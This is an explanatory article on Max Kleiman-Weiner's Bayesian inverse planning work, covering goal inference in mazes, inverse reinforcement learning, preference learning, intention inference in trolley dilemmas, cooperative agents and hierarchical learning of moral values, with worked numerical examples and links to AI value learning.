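# Max Kleiman-Weiner's Bayesian inverse planning and the problem of learning human values

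## How inverse planning works, and the two AI methods it resembles

Inverse planning is a method for inferring what people want, believe or intend from what they do. An observer assumes that other people plan, considers which motives would have led a planner to the observed actions, and gives each motive a probability. Cognitive scientists use the method to model how people understand one another. AI researchers face a closely related problem in value learning, the attempt to have an AI system learn what people value instead of having its designers specify those values by hand.

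Max Kleiman-Weiner, a computational cognitive scientist, has extended inverse planning from simple goals to the intentions behind an act and the moral values behind a choice. On his website, *Max Kleiman-Weiner*, he asks whether people can build moral machines "aligned to our values and autonomy". He earned his doctorate at MIT in 2018 under the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum and now runs the Computational Minds and Machines lab at the University of Washington. He has been an assistant professor of marketing and international business there since 2024, according to the university's profile *Max Kleiman-Weiner*, and its computer science listing adds an adjunct post. He also co-founded Common Sense Machines, a start-up that Google was acquiring in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals*. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated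 Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026), which he co-wrote, lists Washington as his only affiliation.

### From planning to inverse planning

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their actions from them. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman walking down the street who pauses, turns and starts running the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to the place she always meant to reach, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just dropped off a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. An onlooker thinks of such explanations at once, after watching her for only a few seconds.

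Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe this ability as an inference problem in which an observer sees behavior and has to recover the hidden mental states that produced it. Kleiman-Weiner builds on the same idea in the summary of his thesis, *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, adding that an observer can also run a mental model of another person forward to predict what they will do next, or counterfactually to work out what they would have done in other circumstances.

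Philosophers and psychologists had long held that people explain behavior by assuming that others pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. Baker and colleagues turned this assumption into a calculation. They first modeled the forward direction, from goal to action, as a Markov decision process, a standard format for decisions made in stages. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, how each action affects the state, and the reward or penalty that follows.

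Their worlds were small mazes, 17 squares wide and 9 high, in which a dot moved toward one of three lettered goals. The dot could stay put or step in any of eight directions. A straight step had a cost of 1 and a diagonal step √2. Standing still also had a cost of 1, so waiting was never an advantage. Costs stopped once the dot reached its goal. These rules define a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. The expected utility of a step is the negative of the total cost the agent can expect from that step until it reaches the goal.

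A perfect planner would always take the step with the highest expected utility. People do not, and an observer who expected perfection would have no explanation for the first small detour. Baker and colleagues therefore used a softmax rule, which makes good actions likely without making them certain:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × U(action, goal)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′, goal))

Here U is expected utility, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to the agent. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the agent becomes almost certain to choose the best action.

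Bayes' rule turns the planner around:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The first term on the right is the probability that the agent would take these actions if it had this goal, which the planning model supplies. The second is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms for each goal, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to one.

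Suppose an agent is equally likely to have goal A or goal B, and can step left or right. A step left is worth 2 to an agent with goal A and 0 to an agent with goal B, and a step right is worth the reverse. With β = 1, an agent who wants A steps left with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88, and an agent who wants B does so with probability 0.12. One step left raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.88. A second step left multiplies the odds of A by e² again, which raises its probability to 0.98. If β is 0.25, the first step raises the probability of A only to 0.62, because an agent this unreliable would often step left while wanting B.

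| Steps observed | P(A) if β = 1 | P(A) if β = 0.25 | P(A) if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One left | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Two left | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Four left | over 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| One left, one right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An observer who takes the agent to be four times less reliable needs four steps to become as confident as the other observer was after one. The prior also matters. If the observer had initially thought A only 10 percent likely, one step to the left with β = 1 would have raised that to 45 percent, and B would still have been the better guess.

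The prior matters much more in richer settings, because the list of possible goals has no natural end. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer can always fit a path better by inventing more subgoals. A commuter who makes a small detour on the way home might have wanted to visit each street corner in turn, but the prior makes "going home" the better explanation.

### Testing the model against human observers

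To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 99 maze animations. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with three versions of inverse planning, which allowed for a single fixed goal, a goal that could change along the way, or a subgoal before the final one. They also tested a shortcut that uses only the latest step and predicts that the goal is the object the dot just moved toward.

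The changing-goal version correlated with the ratings at 0.97, the subgoal version at 0.93 and the single-goal version at 0.82. The shortcut reached 0.96, but most of the animations had an obvious interpretation on which every model agreed. The mazes with a gap in the wall were more informative. If the dot went around the wall when it could have gone through the gap to reach B, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest steps fitted both equally well. They were considering a route the dot had not taken. All three inverse planning models reproduced this pattern, but the shortcut did not.

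A follow-up experiment separated the models more sharply. Another 16 participants watched a longer stretch of each path and then judged which goal the dot was pursuing at an earlier point. The changing-goal version still correlated with their judgments at 0.95 and the shortcut at 0.91. The single-goal version fell to 0.57 because it had to assign the same goal to every point on a path.

In the first experiment, the single-goal model matched people best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2.0, even though both were fitted to the same ratings of the same paths. The single-goal model can treat a change of direction only as noise, so it fits best with a lower β, which means a less reliable agent. So how rational an agent looks depends on which motives the observer considers.

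The mazes involved no false beliefs, because the dot could always see everything. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied agents with a limited view in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner of a building, finds the Lebanese truck parked there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

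To reach the same conclusion, the model has to infer beliefs and desires together:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The softmax rule is unchanged, but expected utility is now computed from what the student believes rather than what is true. Each truck has its own utility for him, and each step subtracts a little utility. The researchers chose the β that best fit the participants' judgments, so it describes the agent observers imagine and may not describe any real student.

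### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns which actions bring it the most reward. Its designers supply the reward function, which is the field's name for a utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the other end and estimates the reward function that an observed agent appears to be pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set the problem for observed behavior that is optimal. In the notation above, the task is to find a reward function R such that

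U(observed action, R) ≥ U(a′, R) for every alternative a′

This is the softmax rule as β approaches infinity. In the two-goal example, one step left would show that the goal is A, since a perfect agent with goal B never steps left. A step left followed by a step right would fit neither goal. Ng and Russell first describe all the reward functions that would make the observed behavior optimal. They then use a rule of thumb to choose among them, favoring one under which the observed behavior scores as far above its alternatives as possible.

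Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), keep the whole set and spread probability over it:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

They also let the expert make mistakes, choosing actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, which is the softmax rule again. Replacing R with "goal" in their formula gives the one that Baker and colleagues published two years later. Baker and colleagues wrote that action understanding could be called either inverse planning or inverse reinforcement learning, and cited Ng and Russell. They wanted to predict what a human onlooker would conclude, so they checked their model against onlookers' ratings. Bayesian IRL instead estimates the agent's actual reward function, and a machine may then act on that estimate.

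All of this assumes that the person acts as if unobserved. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead puts the person and the robot in one game. Both receive the same reward at every step, R(state, human action, robot action; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over its possible values. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to help.

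In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose her θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. If she acts as if alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone learns only that θ is above one half. Its average guess becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the same robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own turn and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Ordinary IRL would treat making one of each as a small error, but in the cooperative game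 it is a way to teach the robot about her preferences.

### Preference learning

IRL works from actions taken in some environment. Preference learning needs only choices between alternatives, and fits a reward function, or a model's behavior, to them. Someone sees two options, x and y, and says which is better. The usual formula for such data comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

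P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

The function r gives each option a score. A learning algorithm adjusts the scores until the recorded choices become as probable as possible.

The Bradley-Terry formula is the softmax rule for an agent with exactly two actions, "choose x" and "choose y". Write r(x) = β × U(x), and the sum in the denominator of the softmax rule shrinks to the two terms shown here. Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r(x)) gives an equivalent form:

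P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(x) − U(y))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities, multiplied by β. In the earlier example, the agent with goal A valued a step left at 2 and a step right at 0, so when β = 1 it prefers left with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, as before. The formula is often written without β because doubling β has the same effect on the choices as doubling every utility, so β can be included in the scores r.

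Language model developers use comparisons of this kind, in which people or other models judge which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Some developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the language model to score well on it. Others train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward function.

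## Inferring intentions in moral dilemmas and in cooperation

The dot in Baker and colleagues' mazes could only arrive somewhere, but most actions have several effects. Someone who drives to the shops brings home groceries and adds a little pollution, but nobody supposes that they intended to pollute. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) extended inverse planning to distinguish the effects an agent intends from those the agent merely foresees.

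### A test for intention

Moral judgments often depend on this distinction. Under the ethical doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but may not intend the harm. Philosophers test the doctrine with trolley problems. In the "side track" case, a runaway trolley is heading toward five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the "loop track" case, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley will still reach the five unless it hits a man on the loop and stops. Throwing the switch kills one person and saves five in both cases, yet people judge it less permissible in the loop case.

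The 2015 model represents each case as an influence diagram, a chart of causes and effects with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, such as whether to throw the switch. State nodes stand for what happens next, including which way the trolley goes, whom it hits and who dies. Utility nodes give the value of these results to the agent, for example 5 for saving five people and −1 for killing one. The agent's best plan is the set of decisions with the highest expected utility. Throwing a switch slightly lowers utility, so the agent leaves it alone when there is nothing to gain.

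To test whether the agent intended an outcome, the model removes that outcome from the diagram and recomputes the best plan. If the plan changes, the agent intended the outcome, either as an end or as a means. Otherwise, the outcome was a side effect.

| Case | Outcome removed | Best plan without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | The five survive | Leave the switch alone | Intended |
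| Side track | The man dies | Throw the switch | Side effect |
| Loop track | The trolley hits the man | Leave the switch alone | Intended |
| Loop track | The man dies | Throw the switch | Side effect |

On the loop, only hitting the man will stop the trolley, so the bystander needs it to hit him, though she does not need him to die. She therefore intends a harm there that she does not intend on the side track, which could explain why people judge the two cases differently.

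The formal definition identifies the intended outcomes as the smallest set whose removal changes the plan. This matters when an agent has two reasons, each sufficient by itself. Suppose the bystander wants to save the five and also wants the man on the side track dead. Removing either outcome alone leaves her plan unchanged, because the other still justifies it. Only removing both changes the plan, so she intended both.

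The test also covers plans with several steps. In the "side-side track" case, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can divert the trolley onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley toward the five, so a judgment based on that action alone would get the case wrong. The model treats it as the start of a plan to save everyone, because the best plan includes throwing the second switch.

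### Inferring intentions, desires and norms together

So far the agent's values have been known. An observer usually has to infer them along with the intention, which the model does with Bayes' rule:

P(intentions, desires, norms | action) ∝ P(action | intentions) × P(intentions | desires, norms) × P(desires, norms)

The agent's desires are how much it values the lives on each track, which can include wanting someone dead. The norm is either that all lives count equally or that loved ones count for more. The model draws desires and a norm from the prior, works out what an agent with those values would do, and keeps the draw only if that action matches the observed one. It explains surprising choices by random variation in how much the agent values each group, rather than by the softmax rule.

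A simplified calculation with some of the paper's parameters shows how much the people on the tracks matter. In this calculation, Hank throws the switch, wants the people on the main track to live, and always follows his best plan. The observer initially thought there was a 5 percent chance that Hank wanted the people on the side track dead, and a 55 percent chance that he put loved ones first, in which case his brother counts as much as 30 strangers.

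| On the main track | On the side track | Chance that Hank wants those on the side track dead | Chance that he puts loved ones first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strangers | One stranger | 5% | 55% |
| One stranger | Five strangers | 100% | 55% |
| His brother | Five strangers | 9% | 96% |
| Five strangers | His brother | 10% | 6% |

Saving five strangers at the cost of one reveals nothing new about Hank, because he would have thrown the switch either way. Sacrificing five strangers for one makes sense only if he is malicious. If the one he saves is his brother, loyalty explains the choice much better than malice. If he kills his brother to save five strangers, he probably values all lives equally, but the observer now thinks it twice as likely that he wanted his brother dead.

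### How closely the model matches people

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the full model with human judgment by asking 100 online participants about 11 track configurations. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants read that Hank had thrown the switch, then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether this was morally permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. They also used a slider to indicate whether Hank thought all lives should count equally or only those of loved ones.

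The model's estimate of permissibility combines two scores:

permissibility = w × (score for intention) + (1 − w) × (score for lives saved), with w = 0.8

The intention score falls as the observer becomes more confident that Hank meant to harm someone. The lives score rises with the number of lives saved minus the number lost. If Hank saves five people and kills one, the lives score is 0.77. If the observer thinks it 10 percent likely that he intended harm, the intention score is 0.80 and the combined result is also 0.80. If the observer thinks it 50 percent likely, the combined result drops to 0.31, even though the outcome is the same.

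Participants found the act more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer, and less permissible when it killed Hank's brother. They were most likely to infer that Hank intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when the victim was his brother. In every case, however, they were more likely to think that he had acted to save people than to kill them.

The model's predictions correlated with the averaged answers at 0.97. It had five free parameters, but a version without two of them, including the weight w, still reached 0.95, so the value of 0.8 for w is weak evidence about how much people care about intention. The experiment covered only the simple side track layout. The researchers relied on earlier findings for the loop and left the side-side track for later work. Kleiman-Weiner's doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*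 (2018), added studies of longer plans made under uncertainty and of people who do the right thing for the wrong reasons.

Moral theories often consist of absolute rules, such as "never intend harm", but people's moral judgments come in degrees. In the summary of the thesis, Kleiman-Weiner draws on this work to suggest that this is partly because people are uncertain about what the agent intended. The 2015 data fit this idea but don't establish it. Participants answered yes or no, so an average of 0.6 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that 60 percent were certain of one answer and 40 percent of the other.

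As with the student and the food trucks, a close fit to observers' judgments does not show that the observers are right about the agent. Hank is a character in a story, so there is no fact about his intentions to check their answers against. If people tend to see malice where there is none, a model that fits their judgments well will reproduce the mistake.

### Working out what a partner is doing

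Unlike someone judging Hank, someone working with a partner has to act on what they infer about the other person's intentions. In 2016, Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors found that people could tell from a single ambiguous movement whether another player meant to cooperate or compete, and quickly responded in kind. Their model plans cooperation as if one mind controlled the whole group, and competition as the best response to what the other player seems to intend.

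*Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang et al., 2021), which Kleiman-Weiner co-wrote, applied inverse planning to simulated cooks who have to prepare a dish together without communicating. The kitchens are small grids based on the video game *Overcooked*. The recipes call for a chopped tomato, a tomato and a lettuce, or a salad that combines the two. In the first kitchen the cooks can walk around freely, in the second they have to go through a narrow gap, and in the third a counter separates them, so they have to pass food and plates across it. They have 100 time steps to finish.

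The method, called Bayesian Delegation, gives a probability to every way of assigning cooks to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two open sub-tasks, there are four possible assignments, since the cooks can split the sub-tasks in two ways or work together on either one. The prior favors sub-tasks that the cooks can finish quickly. After each step, every cook uses Bayes' rule and the softmax rule to update these probabilities according to how well each assignment explains what everyone has just done. The cook then does its own part of the most probable assignment. When two cooks are on the same sub-task, each plans as though one planner controlled both and carries out its own share.

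Wu and colleagues compared this method with four simpler ones. "Fixed Beliefs" uses the same prior but never learns from what the others do. "Uniform Priors" learns, but starts with every assignment equally likely. "Divide and Conquer" never lets two cooks share a sub-task, and "Greedy" picks the sub-task it can finish fastest without considering the others.

| Method | Steps needed, two cooks | Steps needed, three cooks | Sub-tasks finished, two cooks | Correlation with human judgments |
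|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% | 0.78 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% | 0.69 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% | 0.69 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% | 0.56 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% | 0.17 |

The Divide and Conquer and Greedy methods fail when a counter separates the cooks, because neither method can plan a handover. Cooks that do not learn can also get stuck. If one holds a plate and the other holds lettuce, one of them has to put something down, but neither does. Bayesian Delegation resolves the deadlock because a cook can infer what its partner is trying to do and yield.

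With two cooks, though, learning from behavior saved only about two steps over Fixed Beliefs. A good starting guess mattered more, as the much slower times for Uniform Priors show. With a third cook, learning saved about seven steps over Fixed Beliefs. Bayesian Delegation also worked with unfamiliar partners. A pair of Greedy cooks needed 71 steps, but a Greedy cook paired with a Bayesian Delegation cook needed 59. Averaged over all unfamiliar partners, however, Bayesian Delegation beat Uniform Priors by less than one step, which is within the margin of error.

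The last column of the table comes from a test with people. Participants watched six scenes and judged which sub-task each cook was doing as the action unfolded. Wang, Wu and colleagues recruited 60 people and analyzed the answers of the 45 who had understood the instructions (*Too many cooks*, 2020, an earlier version of the paper). In one scene, a cook puts a chopped tomato on the counter, perhaps to pass it to its partner for plating, or perhaps to free its hands to chop the lettuce. A few steps later, plating becomes the more likely explanation. The researchers set the model's one adjustable number, β, to 1.3 to match the participants' answers, and did not otherwise train the model on human data.

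These cooks never have to learn one another's values, because they all want the same dish and the recipe lists every sub-task. They are uncertain only about who is doing what. Wang and colleagues recognize that this leaves a larger question for machines that work with people, which is what sub-tasks an agent should look for and who decides.

### Cooperating with other cooperators

When people's interests differ, they also need to know whether a partner will return a favor. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent for this problem and called it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff plus the payoff of every other player, weighted by its belief that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator:

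U(self) = R(self) + Σ R(other) × P(other is a Bayesian Reciprocator)

R is a player's payoff, and the sum runs over all the other players. Suppose Bob can give up 1 so that Alice gains 3. He starts with a belief of 0.5 that she is like him, so giving is worth −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 to him, and he gives. If his belief falls below one third, he stops. If it rises to 0.9, he would give up as much as 2.7 for her to gain 3.

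The same act can change Bob's belief about Alice in different ways. If Alice keeps her money at the start, he infers that she is probably selfish. If she keeps it just after he refused to help her, she may be selfish or may be responding to his refusal. If she gives even then, she is probably an altruist who helps everyone. Bob therefore needs to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. The researchers avoid this infinite regress by tracking what an outsider would conclude from the events that both players saw, which works only if the players agree on what happened.

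To see whether such agents could spread, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated evolution. Players interacted and collected payoffs. One player at a time then copied another, with more successful players more likely to be copied, or occasionally switched to a random type. Many of the interactions came from a generator that varied the payoffs and available options, so no two were alike. In a population of ten, where 2.5 percent of actions went wrong, selfish players were most common when pairs met once or twice, and Bayesian Reciprocators were most common when pairs met three or more times. When pairs met nine times, Bayesian Reciprocators remained more common than selfish players until the error rate reached about 30 percent.

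Bayesian Reciprocators also did well when no pair met twice, as long as enough players could watch what others did. Mistakes in observing did more harm than mistakes in acting because they left players with different beliefs about what had happened. Once 7.5 percent of observations were wrong, selfish players won.

The researchers then tested the agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The rivals included players who always defect or always cooperate, an extortion strategy, and several strategies designed for this game. Among these, tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, and Forgiver retaliates once and then cooperates again. Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type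 under nearly all the conditions tested. The older cooperative strategies broke down when more than 10 percent of actions went wrong. The Bayesian Reciprocator, which can dismiss one bad move as an accident if it is already confident in its partner, withstood two to three times that rate.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. Every player's payoffs are visible and measured in the same units. The Bayesian Reciprocator also begins with a list of all the types in the tournament, so the correct type is always among its hypotheses. The researchers varied the initial belief of 0.5 and found similar results, but they left learning the types for later work. The simulations also don't reduce the Bayesian Reciprocator's payoff for its extra computation.

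Other simulations suggest that cooperation doesn't require much theory of mind. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a study in which populations achieved robust cooperation just by responding differently to different partners. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found that cooperation favored less sophisticated theory of mind. The 2025 paper therefore makes a good case that inferring motives can help cooperation survive errors and unfamiliar situations, but a weaker case that cooperation requires such inference.

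### What intentions add to value learning

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that reasoning about human intentions and utility functions may be essential for aligning AI with human values. The model in the 2015 paper helps to show why intentions matter, though that paper makes no such claim about AI. For example, a system that assumed people value every result they foresee from their actions would infer that drivers value pollution.

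Even a system that allows for side effects can be misled. Suppose it watches two people throw the switch on the side track. Both value saving the five at 5. One values the man's death at −1, so throwing the switch is worth 4 to her. The other wants him dead and values his death at +1, so throwing the switch is worth 6 to him. They act the same way, but by the 2015 test the man's death is a side effect for her and part of the aim for him.

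If there were also a brake that would stop the trolley before it hit anyone, using it would be worth 5 to both of them, so she would pull it and he would still throw the switch. A system that was supposed to learn her values but learned his instead would have predicted her first choice correctly, but with the brake available it would kill a man she would have saved.

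## Inferring moral values from choices

The observers of Hank's decision considered only two norms he might hold, counting all lives equally or putting loved ones first. Most people fall somewhere between the two and also give weight to friendship, nationality and other ties. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) extended inverse planning to cover these differences. They wanted to explain how children learn what people owe to one another, including strangers, from only a few adult decisions and judgments.

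### A utility function that includes other people

An agent in the 2017 model cares about its own welfare and about everyone else's:

U(self) = (1 − γ) × R(self) + γ × Σ α(other) × R(other)

R is a person's welfare. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about other people in general, and α sets how much it cares about each one. An agent with γ = 0 is purely selfish. The Bayesian Reciprocator has a similar utility function, but here the weights come from moral principles:

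α(other) = φ(other) + Σ w(principle) × f(principle, other)

The function f is 1 if a principle covers the agent's relationship to the other person and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight the agent puts on that principle. A person's moral theory is the set of these weights. The term φ stands for any attachment the principles leave out, such as love for one particular person.

| Principle | Whom it covers |
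|---|---|
| Self | The agent (γ is 1 minus this weight) |
| Kin | Relatives |
| In-group | People who share a nationality, religion, ethnicity or similar tie |
| All people | Everyone else, without exception |
| Direct reciprocity | Particular people who cooperate with the agent, such as friends and neighbors |
| Indirect reciprocity | Members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends |

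When several principles apply to the same person, their weights add up. If an agent puts 0.6 on kin and 0.2 on all people, a sister gets a weight of 0.8 and a stranger gets 0.2. Without principles, the agent would need a separate α for every person and would have no way to set one for a newcomer.

Welfare in this model can include knowledge, liberty or achievement as well as pleasure, but all of these must be measured on one scale. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes refuse to trade one kind of value for another. They also sketch an extension that subtracts a penalty when an action breaks a rule. The rule could forbid intending harm, which would bring in the intentions from the 2015 model, but their simulations did not include such rules.

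### Working back from help to values

An observer infers a moral theory in the same way as a goal, by asking which weights would have made the observed choices likely. Take an invented example. Ana can give up 4 units of welfare so that someone else gains 10. She gives her own welfare a weight of 0.5 and other people's welfare a weight of 0.5, so helping is worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × α × 10, or 5α − 2. Refusing is worth 0. An observer thinks she is equally likely to hold a kin-favoring theory or an impartial one, and assumes that β = 1. (The 2017 model also scales the weights on the six principles so that they sum to one, which this example ignores.)

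| | Kin-favoring theory | Impartial theory |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on her sister | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weight on a stranger | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of helping her sister | 2 | 0.5 |
| Value of helping a stranger | −1 | 0.5 |
| Probability that she helps her sister | 0.881 | 0.622 |
| Probability that she refuses a stranger | 0.731 | 0.378 |
| Probability of both choices | 0.644 | 0.235 |

Ana helps her sister and refuses the stranger. The probability that she favors kin is now 0.644 / (0.644 + 0.235), or about 0.73. On its own, helping her sister would have raised it only to 0.59, because an impartial person would probably have helped too. The refusal alone would have raised it to 0.66, so it is more informative.

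The observer can now predict how Ana would treat people who played no part in either choice. There is an 81 percent chance that she would help a brother on the same terms, and a 36 percent chance that she would help another stranger.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a hierarchical prior, which lets the observer learn about a group and its members at the same time. They assume that each person's weights vary around an average for that person's group:

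w(person) ~ Normal(group average, variation within the group)

The observer estimates the group average from the behavior of everyone in the group and uses it as a prior, or starting guess, about a new member. If the observer had learned that 90 percent of Ana's group favor kin, her two choices would imply a 0.96 probability that she does too. If only 10 percent did, the same choices would imply a probability of 0.23. The prior makes learning fast, but it also means that the observer can reach very different conclusions about people who behave identically because they belong to different groups.

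The researchers tested this learner in a simulated society of 20 agents, split into two equal groups. The learner observed agents deciding whether to give something up to help someone, or which of two others should receive a benefit. The amounts at stake changed with each decision, and most of the decisions came from the learner's own relatives and group. The learner was given every agent's family ties and group membership, but had to infer which agents had reciprocal relationships.

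The learner quickly made accurate estimates for its relatives and its own group, but remained much less certain about the other group. It identified the wider cooperative community faster than it identified individual reciprocal pairs, which were rare. The smallest of the three runs used 500 decisions, an average of 25 per agent, which is modest for machine learning but much more than a brief observation would provide.

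### Testing the inference on human choices

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the hierarchical method to real answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The car can stay on course or swerve, and each option saves some characters and kills others. By October 2017 the site had collected more than 30 million answers from over 3 million people.

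The characters include children, elderly people, doctors and animals. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing against a red light. The researchers broke these characters and circumstances into 18 abstract features, such as being young or female. A person's moral principles are the weights that person puts on the features. The weighted features of each option add up to its utility, and the softmax rule turns the two utilities into a probability of swerving.

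The study tests whether abstract features and a group prior help to predict moral choices. It does not test the 2017 model's principles of kinship and reciprocity, because the characters are not the respondent's relatives or friends and nobody can return a favor.

Kim and colleagues compiled 130,000 decisions from 10,000 respondents, who each judged 13 dilemmas. They fitted the model to samples of between 4 and 128 people, using each person's first eight answers to predict the other five. They compared the model with three simpler ones.

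| Model | What the weights apply to | Do individuals differ? | Does it learn about one person from others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | Yes | Yes |
| Shared character weights | Each character and circumstance | No | Yes, by treating everyone alike |
| Shared feature weights | Abstract features | No | Yes, by treating everyone alike |
| Separate individuals | Abstract features | Yes | No |

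Using features in place of characters improved the predictions, and so did letting individuals differ. The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew, but the model that treated individuals separately did not, because it uses no data from other people. Eight yes-or-no answers provide little information for estimating 18 weights, so it makes sense that data from other people helped. The hierarchical model can also learn that certain weights tend to go together. For example, someone who highly values saving infants may also highly value saving pregnant women.

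Response times provided a further check on the model. The 1,727 respondents in the United States answered faster when the model was more confident of their choice. Kim and colleagues suggest that an observer could use response times too, since a quick decision may mean that one option was worth far more to the person, while a bad choice made slowly may be a mistake rather than a sign of bad values.

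Sivill (2019) independently tested the hierarchical model in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*. Sivill worried that visitors to a game-like website might not take the questions seriously, and therefore used data from a German laboratory study in which 201 people on a virtual drive had to choose which lane to steer into when there were people in both. The model correctly predicted 82 percent of the choices not used to fit it, and outperformed both a model without the group structure and one that weighted every feature equally.

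The 82 percent is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would get about half of these choices right and a simple rule such as "save the larger number" might do considerably better. Accuracy also depended on the prior, and it rose when Sivill relaxed the assumption that individuals cluster tightly around a group norm. It reached 85.5 percent, the study's highest figure, when each driver's prior included their answers to general moral questions, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. The gain varied a lot between subsets of the data, but it suggests that asking people about their values can add to what we learn from a handful of choices.

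The method worked less well on dilemmas that didn't involve traffic. Sivill tried it on a more varied set of 20 dilemmas, from coma patients to bear attacks, where it was much harder to decide which features to include. Accuracy rose as the number of features increased to seven, then fell, and with eleven features the calculation did not settle on an answer. Kim and colleagues also supplied their features by hand, and left for later work the question of how a learner might discover them.

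### From inferring values to adopting them

An observer can infer someone's values perfectly and still have good reason to reject them. The drivers in the German study gave more weight to children than to the elderly, but Sivill questions whether a machine should do the same, since age may be a characteristic it ought not to discriminate by.

The 2017 model keeps the two steps apart. After inferring what others value, a learner chooses its own weights, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two motives that guide the choice. One is external alignment, in which learners move toward the values of people they value. They choose the weights w that minimize

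Σ α(other) × (distance between w and the other person's weights)²

A child who starts out attached only to a caregiver will copy the caregiver's values. If those include concern for the in-group, the child begins to care about other members of the group, and then to learn from them too. Suppose the caregiver puts a weight of 0.8 on kin, a neighbor puts 0.2 on kin, and the child cares three times as much about the caregiver as about the neighbor. The child's own weight on kin will be (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4, or 0.65. A stronger attachment to the caregiver would move it closer to 0.8.

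The people a learner admires can also change its values. In the simulations, learners who became attached to an impartial moral exemplar moved toward impartial values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give Martin Luther King Jr. as an example, but point out that a charismatic dictator could narrow people's values in the same way. Because external alignment only averages the values already present in a society, it cannot explain how anyone comes to care about people whom nobody around them values.

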